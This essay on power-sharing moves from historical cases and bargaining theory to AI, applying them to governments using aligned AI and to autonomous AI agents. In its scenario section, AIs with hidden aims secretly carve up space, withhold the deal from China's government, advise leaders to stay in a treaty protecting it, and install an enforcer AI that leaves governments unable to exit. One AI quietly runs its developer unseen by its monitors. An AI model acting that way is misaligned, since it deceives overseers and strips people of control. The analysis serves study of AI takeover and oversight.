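# Power-sharing between governments that use AI and between autonomous AI agents

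## How rivals have shared control, and what kept the peace

Power-sharing means that rivals jointly govern a territory, people or institution that each might have preferred to govern alone. Bishops and counts have done it, and so have colonial empires and former rebel armies. Some of these deals collapsed within months, but one joint lordship has lasted more than seven centuries. Most modern research on power-sharing concerns the end of civil wars, when international mediators propose it almost routinely.

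Two kinds of rivals might one day have to divide control of a world reshaped by advanced AI. In *sharing between governments*, the rivals are states or firms run by people, and each uses aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what the people it serves want. In *sharing between AIs*, the rivals are autonomous AI agents, which act on their own aims and which no person can in practice correct or switch off. Nobody has tried either kind of sharing, but there is a record of people sharing power with other people, and there are theories about why some of those deals held.

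The written terms explain little of what kept the peace. A treaty can assign seats, votes and turns, but a party strong enough to ignore the treaty still needs a reason not to. Such a reason is a *support*, meaning a condition outside the text of a deal that makes each side better off keeping the deal than breaking it.

### Andorra, the New Hebrides and Bosnia

Andorra, a microstate in the Pyrenees, has had two lords since 1278. The bishops of Urgell had fought neighbouring nobles for its valleys for almost a century when the king of Aragon, who was sovereign over the region, brokered a charter that made the bishop and the count of Foix joint lords. The count's share passed by inheritance to the kings of Navarre and then to the French crown, and is now held by the president of France, who is co-prince with the bishop of Urgell. Until 1993 the Andorrans paid tribute to the two in alternate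 years. The constitution adopted that year left the co-princes with modest and closely matched powers. Each names one member of the constitutional court, for example, and neither can veto ordinary legislation.

The charter alone could not prevent a seizure. Aragon briefly annexed the valleys in 1396, and Napoleon's empire absorbed them in 1812–13, though the shared lordship came back both times. At first, a king who outranked both lords backed the charter. Later, the main protection was probably that a seizure would have brought so little. A French ruler who took the bishop's half would have gained some mountain valleys but started a quarrel with Spain and the Church. Turnover may have helped too. The pope picks each new bishop, and French voters now pick each new president, so neither co-prince can expect to keep a seized half for long or leave it to an heir.

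Britain and France ran the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu, as a condominium, a territory over which two states hold sovereignty jointly. Their 1906 protocol avoided most questions about who should rule by letting both rule. Each power kept its own administration, and almost every British official had a French counterpart, an arrangement critics nicknamed the Pandemonium. The islands had two health services, school systems, currencies and prison systems, and a single police force with two chiefs and two uniforms. Islanders could choose trial under English common law or French civil law.

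A Joint Court handled matters that neither half could settle alone. It had one British judge, one French judge and a president appointed by the king of Spain. Spain became a republic in 1931, the last president of the court retired in 1939, and the post lapsed. The condominium lasted another 41 years without a neutral judge, which suggests that its survival had not depended on one. French settlers came to outnumber British ones two to one, and petitioners urged a handover to one power or the other, yet neither government took the islands from the other by force. Presumably Britain and France had too much other business with each other to fight over such a small territory. The arrangement ended with independence on 30 July 1980. Its burdens had fallen mostly on the islanders, who were officially stateless and could travel abroad only with a paper signed by both resident commissioners.

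Bosnia and Herzegovina is the harder case, because the parties there had just fought a war over the state itself. The Dayton Agreement of 1995 created a three-member presidency. Voters in one half of the country elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in the other half elect a Serb. The chair rotates every eight months, starting with the member who won the most votes. Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member, became chair in November 2026. Each of the three peoples also holds five of the fifteen seats in the upper house of parliament.

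Both the parties' own armies and foreign enforcement backed these rules. The political scientist Matthew Hoddie points out in *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (2014) that Dayton did not require the Serbs to disarm fully or merge their troops into the government army, so a party that felt cheated could still defend itself. NATO-led troops policed the ceasefire, and an international High Representative later gained the power to dismiss elected officials. The war has not resumed in 31 years, but the settlement kept power divided among the wartime groups. The constitution barred Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, from standing for office because they belonged to none of the three peoples. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination.

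### The bargaining range

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a short calculation to show why even a side that expects to win a war has reason to accept a share instead of fighting. Much later work starts from this calculation.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and takes everything, and B wins with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A the amount *a* and B the amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. What A can expect from fighting is therefore

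*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *a* = *p* − *a*,

and what B can expect is 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers any share *x* above *p* − *a* to war. B keeps 1 − *x*, and prefers that to war as long as *x* is below *p* + *b*. Every share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* thus leaves both sides better off than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, which is exactly what the two would have burned by going to war.

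Suppose A has a *p* = 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose *a* = *b* = 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both sides do better than that under any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, for example, each has 0.1 more than it could expect from war.

The costs in this calculation are relative to the prize. Fearon notes that when two states see little to gain from beating each other, *a* and *b* are large even if neither expects much damage. That fits Andorra and the New Hebrides rather well. The stakes there were so low, compared with everything else at issue between the parties, that almost any division, even a very clumsy one, would have been better than a fight.

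Why, then, do rivals ever fail to agree on a division in the range? Part of Fearon's answer is that each side has private information about its own strength. If A and B are each certain of victory, each expects 0.9 from war, and no division of a prize worth 1 can give both of them that much. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and honest evidence may reveal its plans to the other. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan's confidence rested on better intelligence and an effective plan of attack, and revealing the plan would have spoiled it.

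Lack of information cannot fully explain why wars happen. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that after a few years of civil war the fighters usually know each other's strength accurately, yet some go on fighting for a decade. He adds that Britain went to war in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. He argues that commitment problems often explain the wars that information does not. A commitment problem arises when a deal that is good for both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

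### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. If a dispute allows only two outcomes, there may be no outcome that both sides prefer to war. Fearon accepted this as a logical possibility but doubted that it mattered much. Most disputes involve many issues, and the side that gives way on one can be compensated on another. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Nobody in 1870 proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish crown alternate, because custom and domestic politics ruled it out.

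Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. War is a destructive lottery for the prize, and the parties could instead hold a draw with the same odds and no destruction. In the running example, A would win the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The draw's expected value is therefore 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war, so both should agree to it even if the prize cannot be divided.

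If B loses the draw, it holds nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it fights. A would have even more reason to fight if it lost. Both sides foresee this, so neither agrees to the draw. The underlying problem is that nobody can enforce the result, even though it appears to be that the stake can't be divided. Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute, in which two firms will choose arbitration over a costly lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

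The same reasoning applies to rotation. Only one person at a time can chair Bosnia's presidency, so the parties agreed to rotate the position every eight months. This works as long as every holder gives up the chair on time, but the rule alone does not make them do so.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

Suppose again that the prize is divisible, but A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, with the costs of war unchanged. Today, both sides prefer a deal to war if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. After the change, that range will be 0.8 to 1.0. Because the ranges don't overlap, no fixed division will be better than war for both sides at both times. If they agree today that A gets 0.6, A will later expect 0.8 from a war and will threaten one to reopen the deal. A may sincerely promise today never to do this, but B would be relying on a promise that A will have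 a strong incentive to break.

After the change, fighting will be worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A will be able to demand everything and B will have to give way. Today fighting is still worth 0.3 to B. If A will demand all it can get after the change, the most it can offer B to keep the peace is the entire prize until then. That is enough only if the time before the change accounts for at least 30 per cent of the prize's total value. If the change comes sooner than that, B does better to attack now.

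Fearon argues that the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even when, as here, neither side has misjudged the other's strength or doubts the other's motives, and even if B does not fear an attack. He finds the same pattern in 1914, when German leaders watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would not need to keep its word. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

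Powell's general condition, leaving aside how heavily the parties discount the future, is that a deal breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace saves. Here the shift is 0.3 and the surplus is 0.2. If A's chance rose only to 0.75, the later range would start at 0.65, and any share between 0.65 and 0.7 would suit both sides before and after the rise. A rise to 0.9 in three steps of 0.1 would also leave room for peace, since the parties could adjust the division at each step. Large, sudden gains make deals break down, and a technology that lets one party pull far ahead within a year or two is a likely source of such gains.

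An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 by attacking first and 0.45 if B attacks first, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.10 of the disputed value by fighting. A then needs at least 0.65 of that value to refrain from attacking, and B will leave A no more than 0.55. No division stops both from attacking, although many would leave both better off than fighting. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

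The prize can also strengthen the side that gets it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Shares of power often have this effect, because a party that receives the interior ministry, or a region with its own revenue, is better placed to make its next demand.

Fearon argues that in some cases the rising side can solve this problem by giving away part of its new strength. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century diplomats called this compensation, and expected a state that had gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. Another solution is a guarantor, a third party able and willing to punish whoever breaks the deal.

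### Evidence from civil wars

Researchers have tested this against real deals mostly by studying civil wars, after which enemies have to go on living in one country. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) examined the 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They sorted the terms of each settlement into four types of power-sharing. Political terms reserve offices or seats, as in Bosnia's presidency. Territorial terms give a group its own region to run. Military terms merge the armies, as South Africa did, or let each side keep its own. Economic terms divide revenue, land or aid. Using survival analysis, a statistical method that estimates how long something lasts before it fails, they found that the more of these types a settlement included, the more likely peace was to last. They later reached the same result in *Crafting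 Peace*, which covered settlements up to 1999.

Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, looked at 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that promised to share or divide military power. The parties fully carried out that promise in only half of them, and peace had better prospects where they did. Part of Hoddie's explanation for why power-sharing helps is insurance, since a group that also has cabinet seats or a region of its own can survive the failure of one promise. Signing such terms also shows a commitment to peace that a speech would not, because the leaders who sign give up the hope of ruling alone and are accused by their own followers of selling out.

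Other researchers doubt the result. Paulina Pospieszna and Gerald Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, found that power-sharing rules did not prevent conflict from recurring, and that how a war ended had more influence than those rules on whether power-sharing arrangements came about. Bormann et al. describe the literature as inconclusive or even contradictory, since studies differ on which kinds of power-sharing work. Definitions vary so much that some counts include only nine cases of power-sharing after civil war since 1945.

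Thirty-eight settlements is also a small sample, and enemies who can agree on four kinds of sharing may already have been closer to peace than enemies who can agree on one. Extensive power-sharing goes with peace more often than not, but it does not seem to produce peace on its own. Rwanda's Arusha Accords required extensive sharing between Hutu and Tutsi, and Hutu extremists who rejected the accords turned to genocide in 1994. In Sierra Leone, the 1999 Lomé accord offered the rebel leader Foday Sankoh the vice-presidency and control of the commission over the country's gold and diamonds, but he obstructed the accord until his arrest the next year. Barbara Walter, in *Committing to Peace*, gives much of the credit for peace to outsiders who guarantee both sides' security while the armies disband.

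### Five supports

Five supports explain much of why shared rule has held together among people. In Fearon's terms, each support either lowers what a side can expect to gain from breaking the deal or makes the other side's promises easier to believe.

1. Turnover of rulers. Leaders age, die, retire and lose elections. Whoever seizes the whole prize enjoys it for a limited time, and a party that has lost out can wait for a successor.
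2. Dependence on many people. A ruler who wants to break a deal by force needs soldiers to march, officials to administer the gains and workers to pay for it all. Their refusal, or the price of their consent, adds to the cost of war.
3. Promises that can be checked. Everyone in Sarajevo can see whether the chair has changed hands. Hidden troops or a secret weapons programme are another matter, and a party that cannot rule them out has to plan for the worst.
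4. Outside enforcers, together with mutual need. Aragon stood over the lords of Andorra, and NATO over the parties in Bosnia. Britain and France had no one above them in the Pacific, but each had reasons to stay on good terms with the other.
5. Limited appetite for risk. Most rulers would rather keep 0.6 of a country than stake it on a 60 per cent chance of the whole, because the other 40 per cent may cost them everything they have.

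## Two arrangements: people in charge of AI, or AIs in charge

The effect of each of the five supports depends on who the parties to a deal are. A king is less tempted to seize the other half of a country because he can enjoy it only until he dies, but mortality does not restrain a software agent that wants the territory for itself. One therefore has to identify the parties before asking which supports survive, and this can be hard with advanced AI. A president and an AI may represent the same side, and either may be making the real decisions.

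### Definitions and four tests

When governments share power, their AIs may draft the treaty, inspect the other side's data centres and do all the negotiating, perhaps far better than any diplomat. The deal is still between people, because the AIs act for them. If autonomous AI agents share power with each other, the agents themselves are the parties. People do not decide the terms of that deal, though they may live well under it and may even keep holding elections.

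Some cases fit neither definition. In a world with a single ruler, human or AI, power is not shared. A deal between a government and an autonomous AI would have people on one side and an AI on the other.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales similarly distinguishes between a group of people who use AI to seize power over everyone else and AI systems that seize power themselves. But Bales is writing about seizing power, whereas a deal to share it has several parties, who may be of different kinds. Four questions help to classify them.

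1. Whose aims does the deal serve?
2. Who can amend the deal or leave it?
3. Who can switch off whom?
4. Who bears the loss if the deal breaks?

Each share of power in a deal serves the aims of whoever decides how to use it. Suppose that an AI negotiates a third of the world's computer chips for its country. The deal serves the country if its parliament decides what to run on them, but it serves the AI if the AI decides, even if the country officially owns the data centre.

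A right to amend or leave an agreement is useful only if the people who hold it understand what they agreed to and could survive using it. Britain and France could end their joint rule of the New Hebrides, and eventually did. If a government could leave a treaty only by shutting down its own hospitals and power stations, its right to leave would be little more than a formality.

To be in charge of an AI, people must also be able to switch it off in practice. Bales defines domination as holding illegitimate power over another party, so one party can dominate another without ever using that power. By the same reasoning, an AI that nobody could stop if it disobeyed is not under human control, even if it has always obeyed.

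The question about losses is whether those who decide to keep or break a deal would themselves suffer if it failed. Suffering a loss does not make someone a party to the deal, because if a deal between AIs broke down, the fighting could kill a great many people who never had a say in it.

The answers usually agree, but they can conflict. An AI might serve its country faithfully even though nobody can stop it. Its deals will serve people for as long as its aims stay the same. Another AI might have aims of its own, but its owners can still shut it down. That AI is dangerous, but it is not yet in charge. When the answers conflict, the one about switching off probably deserves the most weight, because people who can't stop an AI have to rely on its goodwill if they got the other answers wrong, instead of correcting the mistake later.

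### Aligned to whom?

Whether an AI is aligned does not fully determine who is in charge, because it can be aligned to a state, a firm or one person. Suppose a president asks an AI to hide a military plan from the legislature. An AI aligned to the president would help, while one aligned to the state, with its constitution and courts, would refuse. One aligned to the firm that built it might first consider how a scandal would affect the firm's sales.

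Bales distinguishes three ways AI could leave people without power. The first is domination. The second is incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a species loses its influence over how civilisation develops. By this definition, humanity is not disenfranchised under a single human dictator, because a human still makes the decisions.

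Two dictators with obedient AI could therefore divide the world between them, and the answer to all four questions would be "people". Almost everybody else might still suffer domination or incapacitation. The New Hebrides partly resembled this on a small scale, with two governments sharing the islands for 74 years while the islanders were stateless. Sharing between governments describes who holds power, not whether they hold it fairly or on behalf of many.

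### AI-enabled and AI-led lock-in

*Lock-in* happens when a regime, a set of values or some other feature of the world becomes stable for a very long time. Researchers who study it use a similar pair of terms. They call lock-in *AI-enabled* when a person or group leads it with the help of AI. For example, a ruler might use AI to watch an entire population and stop anyone who tries to interfere. They call it *AI-led* when one or more AI systems competently pursue a goal and prevent people from changing course. A third category, human-only lock-in, covers regimes that have lasted without significant help from AI.

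These two arrangements correspond fairly closely to two kinds of lock-in. If governments with aligned AI divided the world permanently, the result would be AI-enabled lock-in, while a permanent division among autonomous agents would be AI-led lock-in. But a lone dictator can also achieve lock-in without sharing power, and a power-sharing deal can collapse within months instead of becoming permanent. People who work on lock-in mostly want to prevent arrangements that nobody can undo, whereas the usual complaint about power-sharing deals is that they do not last.

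The lock-in terms also depend solely on who leads. They work well for a dictator with a surveillance system or an AI that has taken over, but less well when a government and two AIs sign the same bargain, or when a government leads in name and an AI tells it what to do.

### A story with both arrangements in it

Both arrangements coexist in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario Steven Veld wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It centers on three AIs. Elara-3, built by the American company Elaris Labs, is aligned. Agent-4, from a rival American company, has its own aims, but more than a dozen countries run it because they fear the United States will leave them behind. Deep-2, China's leading AI, also has its own aims, though Beijing does not know this.

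Elara-3 shows how an AI's principal can change while the AI stays aligned. At first it would have asked Elaris Labs for permission to do anything drastic. Then the President uses emergency powers to concentrate computing power at the company, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Elara-3 then answers to the US government.

The committee also becomes the story's clearest example of power-sharing between governments. People hold all the power on it, though they share it very unequally. To keep its closest allies away from Agent-4, Washington offers them limited votes on the committee. American members alone decide most day-to-day matters, but countries such as Japan, Germany and France get a vote on the most serious ones, including any step that might give the United States a decisive advantage in a global conflict.

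The main bargain comes in December 2027, when the world is close to war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained control of many weapons but put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect Elara-3 to outgrow them soon. So they offer Elara-3 a settlement in which they will leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

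Meanwhile, the United States, China and a handful of other countries sign a public arms-control treaty that halts AI development. At first they enforce it crudely, by closing roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and stationing foreign inspectors at the rest. The three AIs design a more powerful AI, Consensus-1, to take over enforcement. It starts work in the spring of 2028, running on the first of a new kind of chip that can run nothing else, but factories need most of the year to make enough of these chips. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. Most governments know Consensus-1 only as the treaty's enforcer. Apart from the AIs, only the highest levels of the US government know that it will also enforce the division of space.

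Consensus-1 keeps both bargains. Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for space, while Elara-3 serves American goals on Earth. The Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and the remaining countries join a US-led world government. People go to space too, but they have permanently lost three-quarters of it.

The story is more useful for showing how one deal can contain another than as a forecast that such a deal would hold. Veld thinks a collapse into world war is also plausible, and explored the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague on the project, found the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" and suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won. Veld also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations. Veld ran into problems with both, but is unsure whether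 the cause was the idea or a lack of imagination.

### Who the parties really are

| | Public treaty | Division of space | Elara-3's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose aims? | The signatories' and the AIs' | Deep-2's, Agent-4's and the US government's | The US government's and its allies' |
| Who can amend or leave? | The signatories, until Consensus-1 takes over | The three AIs and the White House, until Consensus-1 takes over | The White House decides for it |
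| Who can switch off whom? | Governments can close data centres at first, but no single one can stop Agent-4 | Washington can probably stop Elara-3 but not the other two | Washington can probably stop it |
| Who loses if it breaks? | Almost everyone | All three AIs, and people everywhere | The United States and its allies |

When it is signed, the treaty is largely a deal between governments. They want an end to the race, they send the inspectors, and they can still walk away. Some people discuss leaving as the economic damage mounts in 2028. Then the new chips spread, and by the end of the year a government that wanted to leave would have to defy an AI that runs on most of the world's AI hardware. The arrangement has moved a long way towards rule by AIs, although nobody has amended the treaty. In Veld's account, the leaders allow this because they think the treaty is much narrower than it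 is, because the AIs are far cleverer than they are, and because they see few alternatives apart from war.

China's position shows why an AI's share should not be counted as its country's share. The leading Chinese AI gets half of space, but China gets none of it. Beijing never learns of the division, so it cannot object, and it loses even if everyone keeps the deal. When a deal leaves out a party like Beijing, it helps to consider who loses if the deal succeeds as well as who loses if it fails.

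Elara-3's case is different because it reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides that the deal is the only way forward. The AIs had already settled the percentages by then, but the Americans knew the terms and could have refused them. The division of space therefore combines the two arrangements, since two of the parties are AIs bargaining for themselves and the third is a government bargaining through an AI. The Chinese leadership did not know about the deal and would have seen it as sharing between AIs.

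This is less comfortable because the government that approved the deal had already accepted Elara-3's view of the danger. Shortly before the offer arrived, American leaders had wanted to ignore the threats against them and press on, and Elara-3 talked them out of it.

### Leaders who sign whatever their AIs negotiate

If leaders everywhere signed the agreements their AIs brought them without examining the terms, little would change formally, because a leader could still refuse. Heads of government already sign long agreements they have barely read, and nobody concludes that the officials who drafted them rule the country. But ministries, opposition parties and newspapers read those agreements and look for clauses that give too much away. If an agreement is too complicated for any person to check, a leader's signature is much weaker evidence that people are in charge.

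In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government's AI tells it everything, while the Chinese government's AI tells it about half. The process could look much the same to leaders in both countries, who sign a deal that a trusted AI recommends. The difference is whether the AI has told them what they are signing, and Chinese leaders have no easy way to find out. Asking another country's AI would not help. All three AIs want the hidden deal to survive, so when governments waver in 2028, the AIs all advise them to stay in the treaty.

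An AI could also end up in charge without hiding anything, by gradually shaping what its leader believes and wants. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, since people would still be making the choices, but thinks it raises similar issues. It is hard to draw a sharp line between this and ordinary advice, because good human advisers also change leaders' minds, and leaders are often better for it.

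The most useful evidence of whether a government is still in charge may be what happens when its leader rejects terms its AI has negotiated. If the government has the AI renegotiate and gets different terms, the government is still a party to the deal. A government that has never refused anything may or may not be in charge, and its signing the agreements doesn't settle the question. It could test this by occasionally refusing something minor to see whether the refusal has any effect.

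### A firm that AI runs

The definition of power-sharing between governments includes firms that people run. DeepCent, the Chinese company in the scenario, barely qualifies because Deep-1, the predecessor of Deep-2, handles the company's security, writes its training code and chooses its experiments. The staff monitor Deep-1 and give it instructions, but Veld describes it as "de facto running the show". Real companies have started to move in this direction. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister in November 2026 that AI companies now use AI to build their next models.

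Owners can delegate this much to an AI and still control their firm. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. An AI could likewise run a firm for owners who collect the profits, set its goals and can replace it with another AI. If such a firm joined a power-sharing deal, its owners would be the party to it.

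DeepCent is different because Deep-1 has its own aims and the people who monitor it do not know what it is doing. They keep some control over what runs on their machines, and they freeze their copies of Agent-4 when they start to worry about them. But they rely on Deep-1 to help interpret the evidence, so their decisions about which AI to stop depend partly on its advice. A deal DeepCent signed at this point would serve Deep-1 at least as much as the shareholders.

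Owners can also lose control of a firm without any AI trying to take it. Each task they hand over to AI makes it a little more expensive to take the work back, and eventually they may be unable to afford it. It would be hard to say exactly when people stopped running such a firm, and a partner that had signed a deal with the owners might find out late that it was now dealing with AIs.

### What governments say they intend

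In autumn 2026 several governments said that people should stay in control of AI. They were vaguer about which people, and about how.

The United States and China had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference is probably branding, but a binding agreement would have to specify which systems it covered.

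Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not report that Trump agreed. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump told reporters that both leaders saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

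The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways that do not quite match: humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes; the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and no major military operation should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone that picks a single target, but the other two might not. The Chinese account contains nothing about military decisions, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

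Even the strictest version leaves a large gap, because people can be involved without being in control. An officer who approves every strike an AI recommends is involved, as is a leader who signs whatever an AI negotiates. Xi's phrase, "human control", is stronger, but a ruling party, an elected parliament or a single general could each satisfy it. Thorbecke suspects that Beijing means it sincerely, since the party has little to gain from autonomous machines that might threaten its grip on power.

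Neither government offered to share anything. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China, and three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Humans could keep control of AI whether governments share power or one government wins.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be a force for good that stays out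 of the hands of bad actors.

This goes further than the American and Chinese accounts, because it covers both whose aims AI serves and who can intervene. But the guardrail about aims is that "AI does what we want", and Burnham did not define "we". Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers do not face competitive elections, so a compact that all its members could sign would presumably have to drop that condition or leave it vague. Burnham also did not explain who would decide which actors are good, or what governments should do when each government's AI does what that government wants but the governments want different things.

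Intending to keep people in charge may also not be enough. The AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. The warning came in a letter that Burnham read out to Parliament's Liaison Committee and that Byrne reproduces in part. The institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

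## Ageing, death and replacement

Turnover helps keep a power-sharing settlement stable because nobody can enjoy a seized share for ever. Suppose that two rulers each hold half of a territory, and one has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war. Fighting would raise that ruler's expected share from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of a tenth of the territory's output for each year the ruler stays in power. If the ruler's losses from the war equal two years of the territory's whole output, fighting is worthwhile only for someone who expects to rule for more than 20 years. A ruler of 70 would do better to keep the peace, while one who expected another century in office would gain ten years' output and lose two. Real rulers may also care about their heirs or their party, and most people value distant years less than near ones, so the cut-off would vary a good deal.

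The side that got the worse deal can also wait instead of fighting. A bishop of Urgell who cannot work with the French president will have another president to deal with in a few years. Rulers who expect to lose power soon may also treat the losing side more generously. *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2009) models a society in which different groups hold power at different times. In the model, frequent changes of power do less damage than a permanent ruling group, even though a permanent group has to live with the results of its decisions, because the changes encourage groups to compromise.

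But a successor may reject the deal. In the earlier example of A and B, A accepts any share above 0.5 because war would cost it 0.1. If A's next ruler expects war to cost only 0.02, A will need at least 0.58, and a deal that gives it 0.52 will not outlast the present ruler. The two sides could still agree on a new division, but *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (Wolford, 2012) treats the prospect of such renegotiation as a commitment problem, since today's leader cannot bind the next one. In the model in *Wars of Succession* (Wolford, 2018), this problem can lead a foreign state to attack a leader it knows to be peaceful, because a decisive war would settle the division before a more hawkish successor could reopen it.

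Rivals may also provoke new leaders to find out whether they will fight. Binghamton University describes research by Amanda Licht, Cathy Xuanxuan Wu and Scott Wolford on this "turnover trap", which can lead to a war that both leaders would have preferred to avoid. Ageing strongmen make the uncertainty worse, because a partner may not know who will inherit the deal. An article in the British magazine Prospect argues that naming a successor rarely goes well for such leaders, and that they tend to cling to power and get rid of challengers instead.

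### How much changes when a leader dies

Leaders often lose power when the economy does badly, so comparing growth before and after they leave would confuse the leader's effect with that of the slump. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. The paper estimates that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. It finds this effect in autocracies but not in democracies, and the effect was strongest where the autocrat faced the fewest constraints. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) notes that this shows leaders matter in general, but is little evidence about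 any particular leader.

Jones and Olken's later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2007), covers 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Its main comparison is limited to the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, because luck then largely decided whether the leader lived. A bomb in a Munich beer hall would probably have killed Hitler in 1939 if he had stayed another 13 minutes, but he left early to catch a train because bad weather had ruled out a flight to Berlin.

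Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and the difference remained ten years later. Assassinating a democratic leader had no such effect. Some of the gap could come from autocrats who survive an attempt and crack down, although Jones and Olken think the successful attempts explain most of it. They report in a footnote that natural and accidental deaths changed institutions much less, and only in extreme autocracies.

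That fits Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases. Good Authority, a political science website, reports that coups occurred in 6 per cent of cases when a dictator died in office, compared with 32 per cent when one left in some other way. The contrast probably exaggerates the calming effect of a natural death, because dictators who die in office tend to have had secure regimes already.

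Evidence about war is more directly relevant to power-sharing, but there is less of it. In their study of natural and accidental deaths, Jones and Olken saw no unusual change in foreign or civil wars, though wars are so rare that their sample could easily have missed a change. Assassinating a leader made an existing small conflict about 33 percentage points more likely to intensify, and there is weak evidence that it ended large wars sooner. It had no visible effect on whether new wars began. These studies do not record whether a new leader kept a bargain with a rival, so they can only suggest how much a partner's death would matter.

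### Stalin without old age

A regime can survive its leader's death and still change course. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. The Communist Party stayed in power in both countries. Caplan concludes that "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

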